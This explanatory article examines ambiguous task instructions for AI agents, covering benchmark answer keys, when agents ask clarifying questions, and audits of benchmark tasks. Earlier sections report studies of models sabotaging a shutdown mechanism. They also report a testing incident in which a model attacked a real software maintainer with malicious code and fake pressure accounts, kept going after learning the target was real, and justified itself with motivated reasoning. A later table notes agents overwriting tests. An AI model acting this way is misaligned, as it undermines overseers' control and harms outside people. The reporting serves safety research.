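"Loophole" is probably the better word, since a rule against changing flights makes little sense if any customer can get round it. The answer key is still too strict, because it penalises an agent for following the policy's text, and the text doesn't put the purpose first. Mistakes in answer keys are also common in this kind of test. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark's predecessor. It drops the others because of ambiguous descriptions, keys that contradicted the policy and other faults.

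### Models that did not allow a shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models working through simple maths problems sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when Palisade had told it in advance to allow the shutdown.

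Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a simpler explanation for this behaviour than self-preservation. The user had asked the model to finish the maths and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without making clear which mattered more. The researchers built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

| What the instructions said | Runs with immediate compliance |
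|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the maths | 100% |

In the last three versions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in every run, with 500 runs each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate for that exact wording is probably below about 0.3%. The researchers did not claim that the wording would work elsewhere.

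The 7% figure overstates how defiant the model was. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early. The researchers also noticed that the model sometimes stopped acting altogether because it interpreted this as the way to accept a shutdown.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the view that it misunderstood the instruction. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these cases, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room. If a voice announced that taking the next key would end the game early, most players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle. The maths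 problems were also trivial, which was another reason to think that the real test might be something else.

A reader of the post objected that the advance warning was hardly ambiguous. The reader argued that you wouldn't hide your pen during a maths quiz if the person who set it had told you to let anyone take the pen who tried.

Palisade's stronger reply was that it had also tried clearer instructions. In one, the model was told that it must allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and that this took priority over literally any other instruction. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. An unclear order of priority can't explain the remaining resistance, because the instruction made the order explicit. Google DeepMind's strict scoring can't explain it either, because Palisade counted only successful sabotage. When the Google DeepMind researchers tried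 Palisade's clarified prompts in their own test, they also found these prompts less effective than their own, which they took as more evidence that models are very sensitive to wording.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Since the instruction is equally clear in both places, the difference suggests that compliance depends on an instruction's position as well as its meaning, perhaps because models treat the user's request as more immediate.

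The resistance was far from universal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers one of the 13 models separately and argues that most results for the other 12 could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Google DeepMind has good evidence against a strong survival drive, since telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced made no difference. But a model without that drive could still understand an instruction to stop, but give more weight to finishing its task. The version with the shutdown at the end doesn't rule this out, because it removes the reason to resist along with the conflict. The sentence about priority doesn't either, because it strengthens the instruction as well as clarifying it.

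Another reader argued that putting the task first is exactly what people should worry about. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so the reader expected more capable models to work this out in too many situations for developers to write an exception for each. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that a model is much less dangerous if a sentence about priorities is enough to control it than if it has lasting goals of its own. They disagree about future models, which neither experiment tested.

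Unclear priorities best explain most of the non-compliance in the original test, at least in Gemini. They don't explain why some models continued under Palisade's clearest instruction. Some may still have taken the test for a puzzle, and others may have put the task ahead of the instruction.

### When the model learns that the target is real

A more serious case arose in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's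 maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

One could reasonably argue that the model had misunderstood its situation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately provided internet access, turned off the safeguards against hacking, and not told the models to stay off the internet. AISI also said at first that it didn't know when the agent understood that its actions were real. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given this setup. The model's task was to hack something, and it described the maintainer as a "persona". If it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it understood the instruction but was wrong about the facts.

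If that was the explanation, the attack should stop once the model learns that the maintainer is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the internet was real. The model then continued from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access. In separate runs, the researchers asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise.

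After about four of the added statements, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it still attacked the maintainer or prepared to in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked or prepared to in three of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding, because the model had the relevant facts and could draw the right conclusion when asked, but did not act on it. The wording clearly mattered, since an explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. But a solver who can say that an action is out of scope has already inferred the rule, so the missing prohibition was at most a loophole. In the other three runs, the model most likely disobeyed the instruction. One possible excuse is that the edited summary contained contradictory statements, which the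 model noticed in its reasoning.

The separate question may also have prompted reasoning the model didn't do while working. Only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Someone who knows a rule can break it because they didn't think of it, which is neither a misreading nor a deliberate use of a loophole.

The model's explanations make an honest mistake less likely. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered no and gave poor reasons, such as the presence of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Random errors would have supported both conclusions.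 The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive was completing the task.

But a model that has seen many simulated exercises has some reason to expect another, and that expectation would have been correct in these reruns, because AISI simulated everything. This makes it harder to tell what the model would do if it were certain that its target was real.

Anthropic ran similar tests on earlier incidents, in which an outside company had accidentally connected its hacking exercises to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. This fits a careless misreading of the task's scope.

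Mythos 5 had behaved differently in another of those incidents. At one point in the rerun, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be from about 11% to 88%. The model kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. It could judge the evidence, since separate copies, shown each piece in isolation, classed 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognized such signs after only 1% of its actions.

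Anthropic first said that its models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have relied only on what the models said they believed.

A single unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated alternative. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, where 16 statements had no effect. Where the statements appeared may partly explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent output, while AISI put its statements in a summary that the model read before carrying on for many more steps.

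In Anthropic's test of a different message, a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A reader who had only misunderstood the scope would not usually need to be told again after three steps.

AISI also ran 100 new simulated scenarios, each naming an in-scope target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most 8% for the six other models. When Mythos 5 did not try this, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle. Newer Anthropic models more often wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, and they attacked in at most 1% of runs. They were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so their lower attack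 rate may not hold in situations they take to be real.

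## Asking, assuming or answering every reading

A solver that is unsure what its instructions mean has four options. Suppose the task is again "Report the average response time", for the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 seconds. The solver can ask whether the author wants the mean or the median. It can assume one and say so, as in "20 seconds, taking the average to be the mean". It can assume the mean without saying so and report 20 seconds. Or it can answer both readings, with a mean of 20 seconds and a median of 3.

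*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) made answering every reading a research task. A system has to find every plausible answer to a question and rewrite the question for each one, so that the reader can see which reading each answer belongs to. The researchers worked with 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, an existing set of factual questions, and found that more than half were ambiguous. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposes that the system instead ask the user one question and use the reply to choose the reading.

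Answering every reading works well for short factual questions, because giving two numbers takes little more work than giving one. It works badly for long tasks, because the readings multiply. Six independent gaps with two possibilities each make 64 versions of the work. Some actions, such as sending a contract to a client, also allow only one version. A solver can also list only the readings it has thought of, so one that does not know about the website's 90-second cut-off will not offer a third answer that leaves out failed requests.

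### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose acting on the wrong reading would waste 60 minutes, and a question would cost 5. If the solver thinks there is a 30% chance that its reading is wrong, going ahead wastes 18 minutes on average, so it should ask. If the chance is 5%, going ahead wastes 3 minutes on average, and the question isn't worth it. In general, the solver should ask when

p × L > c,

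where p is the chance of a wrong reading, L is what the wrong reading would cost, and c is the cost of the question. With these costs, the break-even point is a doubt of 5/60, or about 8%.

This is a simple case of a calculation that *Value of Information* (2026) applies to AI agents and traces to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. The agent estimates how well it would do by acting now, and how well it would do on average after hearing the answer. It asks the question if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. A question is therefore worthless if every possible answer would lead to the same action, as with the average of the values 1 to 5, where both readings give 3. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes a similar account of when people ask, in which doubt matters more when a wrong action would do more harm.

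Stating an assumption reduces the time lost if the solver's reading is wrong (L), but not the chance that it is wrong (p). If the author reads the solver's note and corrects the assumption after 10 minutes instead of 60, a 30% chance of being wrong means an average loss of only 3 minutes, and going ahead becomes better than asking. This only helps if the author reads the note in time and the solver can undo the work.

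The rule assumes that the author is available and knows the answer, and it ignores that the solver might find the answer without help, for example in a project's files. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that searches for the missing information leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, but after each failed search, the next is no more likely to succeed, and often less likely. An agent that asks can do other work while it waits. The drawback of asking therefore depends on what else the person and the agent could be doing.

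The most serious omission is that the solver has to estimate p. A solver who has never thought of the median will set p to zero, and then no value of L justifies asking. Most of the experiments on AI agents are about this problem.

### Choosing without noticing, or without saying

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on building predictive models from tables of data. One original task was to predict the column "count" in bicycle-sharing data. In the ambiguous version, the researchers renamed that column "val_1", added an invented column, "val_2", with the same range of values, and told the agent to predict "value". They adjusted the invented column to be roughly as predictable as the real one.

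Across 51 such tasks, the agents built a model for an unintended target in 39% to 63% of runs, depending on the agent. A coin toss between two equally plausible columns would be wrong half the time, so these rates don't show bad judgment. The problem is that at most 4% of final answers mentioned the choice in a way that would have let a user overrule it, even though some agents had acknowledged the ambiguity in their working notes.

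Nobody had invited the agents to ask questions. When the researchers allowed one question of fewer than 50 words, which another model answered truthfully, GPT-5.4 chose the intended target in 71% of runs, up from 27%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 96%, up from 55%. The agents could mostly use the missing information once they had it.

They were less good at recognising when they needed it. Under an instruction that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. A second set of 61 tasks left out how the predictions would be scored, which determines, for example, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels. But under the same kind of instruction, GPT-5.4 asked in none of these tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 5%. A more permissive instruction produced more questions, but many were needless. On clear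 versions of the target tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style.

The difference may arise because anyone who opens the data can see two columns with odd names, but nothing there shows that a scoring rule is missing.

Instructions had a similar effect in an earlier study of programming. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail. It then gave agents either the original or the shortened version, with weaker or stronger encouragement to ask. In the table, a missed question means the agent did not ask about a shortened issue, and a needless one means it asked about a complete issue.

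| Model | Missed, weak encouragement | Needless, weak encouragement | Missed, strong encouragement | Needless, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With no encouragement, the models almost never asked. Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, which is no better than asking about nothing if the aim is to tell the two kinds of issue apart. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. All four models are now out of date, but they were failing at an easy version of the problem, because the shortened issues had obviously lost a lot of detail.

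### Missing goals and missing rules

The kind of information that is missing also matters. AM-Bench, by Huang and colleagues, has 48 tasks, each in seven versions. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, supplying its tools and managing what it reads.

| What the request left open | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
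|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Unclear goals reduced completion by an average of 57 percentage points, whereas unclear constraints produced the 73-point fall in compliance mentioned earlier. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and may then realise that something is missing, but one that doesn't know a file is forbidden can open it and finish the job without learning of the rule.

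Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so agents that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed to finish. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This raised the share of runs that finished and complied by about 15 percentage points when goals were unclear, but by only about 3 when constraints were unclear, because agents seldom asked about constraints. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question would have recovered all the missing information and that the agent had not already broken a rule.

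How often agents asked also depended on the harness, the software around the model. With the same models, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with an unclear request when using a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses.

### What agents gain by asking

In a separate part of Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to question a simulated user (GPT-4o) that had the complete issue. Agents then solved up to 74% more issues than with the shortened version alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of the score it got when given complete issues, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 61%.

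An agent can also ask a question and then fail to use the answer. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and searched the code for them anyway. It solved 40% of the issues where it had this information and 48% of the others. The answers brought little benefit, but these figures don't prove that they did harm, because the model may have asked about harder issues.

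In the LHAW experiments, Pu and colleagues deleted information from 285 tasks and tested agents on them, first without and then with a tool for questioning a simulated user. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On 100 tasks that involved various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 47% to 78% when it could question the user, although it had solved all of the complete versions. On 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 questioned the user in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11% and stayed at 79%.

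Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user, running it 300 times with each description. When told that the user was waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It thus got about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions. The rule for asking predicts this result if the agent drops its least useful questions first, so the model evidently had some ability to pick out the questions that mattered.

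People may be better at choosing questions. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "task alignment" to mean working out which task a user wants before starting on it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's intention. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated user wants a particular toy excavator but begins with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns. After each turn, it ranks 15 candidates in a separate conversation that the user doesn't see. It succeeds if the right one is ranked first when it stops talking.

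The 14 models succeeded on average in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks, compared with about 7% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after one or two turns in all three areas. Longer conversations alone were not enough, since the small model Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns and did worse than average.

When 50 people played the assistant for five products, with a more detailed opening request, they found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. With so few sessions, the lead over the best model could be luck, but the lead over the median is less likely to be. When Dai and colleagues then gave the models the people's conversations and asked them to guess the product, the models' median score rose to 49.5%. So people did better because they got more useful answers, which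 the models could interpret about as well.

Training can also teach a model to recognise when it is uncertain. After the team trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping task, its success rate on new products rose only from 15% to 24%, but the share of cases in which it was confidently wrong fell from 53% to 19%. Most of that drop came from cases where the model was still wrong but now uncertain, which at least gives it a reason to ask.

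More recent models still ask few useful questions in tests. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all kinds of task, the models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about one the user had already stated.

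The simulated user's answers in that test were often poor too. Of these answers, 78% added details that were not part of the task, and 9% contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the rest. Real users also misremember and change their minds, which makes asking them less useful.

In real use, however, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to Anthropic data cited in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A count of questions doesn't show how many were necessary, or how many necessary ones the agent failed to ask.

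### Relying on the model to guess

Most people who write instructions for a model leave some requirements out and hope the model will meet them anyway. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often it does. They collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They then wrote prompts that each stated half the requirements for a task, and checked the models' output against all the requirements for that task.

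In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was highest for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. This is a problem because authors are also likely to forget the unusual situations.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update. When the researchers compared successive versions of the same models, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer whose prompt never mentioned skimming would have had no warning, because the prompt had worked until then.

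Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Current models follow long instructions better, so the size of the drop is out of date. Yang and colleagues found that a search program could improve a prompt by removing requirements the model already met without being told.

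### When only the original counts as correct

Ambig-SWE, LHAW, Ambig-DS and AM-Bench all start with a clear task and make it less clear. Researchers can then compare the unclear version with the original, but only the original reading counts as correct, so a solver who picks another reasonable reading fails.

The scheduling task in AM-Bench is an extreme case. The complete request forbids the agent to open certain protected material, and the relevant tool descriptions warn that it contains private information. The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The grader still treats opening the protected material as a violation, so an agent can fail by doing what the request suggests. This is closer to a misstatement than a missing requirement. Some of the 73-point fall in compliance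 therefore comes from agents that followed their instructions, although the published averages don't show how much.

Pu and colleagues tried to remove altered tasks of this kind, but their filter applies to a task only if every failed run ends in the same state. If a shortened request has three reasonable readings and the failed runs are split between the two that the grader rejects, the filter skips the task, and it stays in the benchmark as one that agents cannot do without the missing information.

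The shopping experiment has the same weakness. A parent who says "I need something to keep him busy" might be happy with any of several toys, but the experiment accepts only one particular excavator. A success rate of 22% therefore doesn't mean that 78% of real shoppers would be dissatisfied. The comparison between people and models is safer, since both had to find the same product.

Stoisser and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, calling the intended target a scoring convention and saying that an agent should notice the ambiguity and ask rather than guess. Their count of silent choices is more informative than the fall in the agents' scores, because an agent that picked the other column and clearly said so would have lost just as many points.

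Grading by outcome can also give agents credit for guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes a review of 78 successful runs in which agents had to pick an item on a website after an ambiguous request. The agent chose while at least two readings were still open in 69 of these runs, and had received an answer that settled the request's meaning in only three. The guesses were still better than chance. Even if all 34 failed runs were also unresolved guesses, the agents would have been right in 69 of 103 cases, or 67%, compared with 50% for a blind choice between two items. The agents probably shared some of the task authors' reading habits, which would help them in this test but might mislead them with a different user.

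Researchers can avoid both errors by grading the decision to ask. In the ambiguous tasks of *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the agent should ask a question that distinguishes the candidates before it changes anything. The study also counts needless questions on clear tasks, which ranged from 2.6% of runs for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But this grading treats asking as correct whenever a task is ambiguous, even though, by the rule for asking, a 5% chance of wasting an hour's work doesn't justify a five-minute interruption.

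Naturally vague requests would make a more realistic test, and SWE-bench contains plenty of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose not to use them because they have no verified complete version to compare with. They found that real vague issues contain more code snippets and error messages than the artificially vague ones they created. These details may make a real issue easier for an agent to solve but harder to recognise as incomplete.

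A grader could instead store a separate answer for each reasonable reading, an approach similar to AmbigQA's. It would accept either 20 or 3 for the average response time and record separately whether the solver said which average it used. Someone would first have to find the readings, and the task's author is badly placed to do that.

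## Checking a task definition before it is used

An author who can't see a second reading of a task can ask other people to look for one. The best people to ask are those who haven't seen the intended answer, since seeing it makes the intended reading more obvious.

### Solving, restating and formalizing

The most direct check is to have several people solve the task from its text alone. Each person writes down their answer and a sentence on how they interpreted the task. The author needs both because different interpretations can lead to the same answer. For example, "the average of the values 1 to 5" could mean the mean or the median, and both are 3.

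If the solvers split between the mean and the median, the text is ambiguous. If they agree with each other but not with the key, the author has probably left out a requirement, misstated the task or made a mistake in the key.

A small group of solvers can miss an uncommon reading. If a share q of competent people would choose a reading the author did not intend, the chance that at least one of n independent solvers chooses it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With five solvers, that chance is 67% if one person in five would choose the reading, but only 23% if one in twenty would. The chance will be lower if the solvers trained with the author, because they share the author's habits.

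When a task takes days to solve, a reader who hasn't seen the solution can restate the task instead of solving it. The restatement has to use different words, because repeating "give the average time" doesn't show how the reader understood it, while "add up the five times and divide by five" does. This works well for misstatements, because the author gets back a task they did not want. It works less well for missing requirements, because a reader who has never heard of the website's 90-second cut-off won't mention failed requests, and an author who assumes those requests are excluded may not notice the gap.

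Once someone has found two readings, the author can add an acceptance example, which is an input together with the output a correct solution must give. The input must be one for which the readings give different outputs. "For 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, report 20" rules out both the median (3) and the mean without the failed request (2.5). For the log-display task with the undefined flag, Yao and colleagues recommend adding a sentence that defines the flag and an example with automatic scrolling off, the only setting in which the flag's two meanings differ.

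In software and mathematics, two people can formalize the statement separately and test whether their versions are equivalent. If they write programs, a computer can run both on thousands of random inputs. If one program computes the mean of a list and the other the median, their outputs will differ almost at once, and the first list on which they differ can serve as the acceptance example. Random inputs are less likely to include special cases such as an empty list, so the testers should add those by hand.

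People who write two versions of a mathematical statement can try to prove that each implies the other. The proof should translate one version into the other without solving either. In ordinary logic any two true statements imply each other, so proving both versions separately would not show that they express the same problem. Running an AI prover on each version can also expose one that is trivially true or false. Neither check reveals a condition missing from the original text, such as the one omitted from Erdős's 1995 wording of problem 75.

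### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned advice of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, published reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist has two main criteria. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded.

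To meet the first criterion, developers should, for example, name the required software versions in the prompt, prevent the agent from accessing the answers and confirm that a reference solution works. They should also investigate odd results, such as agents failing tasks that look easy. For outcome validity, the grader should accept equivalent ways of writing an answer and every final state that a successful agent could reach. The prompt should state any format the grader expects.

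Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The team then measured the effect of some of the flaws.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success when a request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
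| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unvalidated AI judge | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Score of one leading agent 28 points too low |

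The agent that did nothing on τ-bench scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which got 35%. The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for the command SLEEP in a log without checking that the database had run it, so agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. The repairs reduced the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

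Most of these flaws let bad solutions pass. Few items on the checklist concern whether the prompt has a single reading, so a benchmark could satisfy nearly all of them and still contain an ambiguous request such as "the average response time". Some developers now report how well their own work meets the checklist, as in *Automating ML for Science* (2026).

### AI models as auditors

Having several people solve every task is too expensive for a large benchmark, so researchers have tried using AI models to audit tasks instead. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which prompts a language model to look for inconsistencies in a task's instructions, reference solution, grading code and software setup. In one bioinformatics task, the instructions asked for all genes meeting a certain criterion, but the reference solution dropped two samples that the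 instructions did not mention. All five models in the study reported this problem, which the experts who had reviewed the task had not flagged.

That task belongs to a set of 50 that experts had reviewed independently of BenchGuard. Their corrections addressed 24 separate problems, of which 21 were missing or ambiguous information in the instructions. The best single model found 13 of the 24, and the five models together found 20, for less than $15 in total. Tu and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether each report matched a correction. When they tried two other models in that role, the count of 20 fell to 19 with one and 17 with the other.

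Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built an auditor for many kinds of benchmark (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026). For each task, a model estimates whether most of five experienced developers, given only the prompt, could reliably produce a solution the tests accept. A task that is hard but clear counts as sound. The procedure resembles having several people solve the task, except that the developers are hypothetical and one model estimates how all five would do.

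This auditor reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. If 73% of the flagged tasks had a major fault, the overall share would be about 19%, plus any faulty tasks the auditor missed. This correction is rough because the 56 findings came from only 12 of the benchmarks.

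In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI auditors to help repair Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line. They repaired 28 tasks, and in 57% of those the instructions did not match the tests. When they ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions, scores changed by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places.

| Auditor and benchmark | Known problems found | Reports that matched a known problem |
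|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard's best model, 50 bioinformatics tasks | 13 of 24 (54%) | 39% |
| Automated Benchmark Auditing, same model and tasks | 15 of 24 (63%) | 50% |
| Automated Benchmark Auditing, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 58% |
| Terminal-Bench project's own auditor | 20 of 28 tasks (71%) | 57% |

The Terminal-Bench figures are probably too favourable, because AI auditors helped find the faults that the project repaired, and Wang and colleagues used those repairs as their standard. Both rows therefore partly measure how well AI auditors agree with each other.

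A report that matches no known problem may still reveal a real one. BenchGuard's five models produced 383 reports, including duplicates, and 272 of them did not match any of the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues sorted these 272 by hand and judged that 24, covering just five tasks, were strong evidence of further faults. Most of the others were complaints about the grading that showed no harm, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information the agent already had. About two-thirds of the 383 reports were therefore of little use, but the sorting took less than an hour.

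In a small test, Buchanan and colleagues also had people review all 34 tasks, including those the auditor had passed. The auditor had flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed 12 of them. They also found at least three faults it had missed, including an exam question with two plausible answers. The only expert correction that all of BenchGuard's models missed entirely also concerned an ambiguous phrase, "frequency ratio". Auditors may be better at finding missing requirements, which show up as a mismatch between the text and the code, than at noticing that a phrase has two meanings, but two cases are too few to be sure.

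### Four ways to score two readings

Some tasks will still go into use with two readings. Suppose a solver must report the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 and say which average it used. A grader with one key accepts only 20, the mean. A more lenient grader also accepts 3, the median, since both answers are correct under a reasonable reading. Another grader could keep a separate key for each reading and mark the answer against the reading the solver named.

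| Solver's answer | One key | Any reasonable reading | Separate keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is 20 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The median is 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The mean is 3 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The median is 20 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only separate keys give the right result in all four cases. They also require the most work, because somebody has to write out and solve every reading. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) similarly proposes writing out the possible meanings and judging each separately when deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

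Giving credit for any reasonable reading is simpler, but it rewards a solver for finding the easiest reading. If the mathematicians who assessed Aletheia's work on Erdős's problems had accepted every misreading as reasonable, they would have counted 63 solutions instead of 13.

The fourth rule compares the solver's answer with the distribution of answers that people give. It comes from research on annotators, the people who label examples for training and testing AI systems. Researchers had usually taken a majority vote or averaged the labels, treating disagreement as random error.

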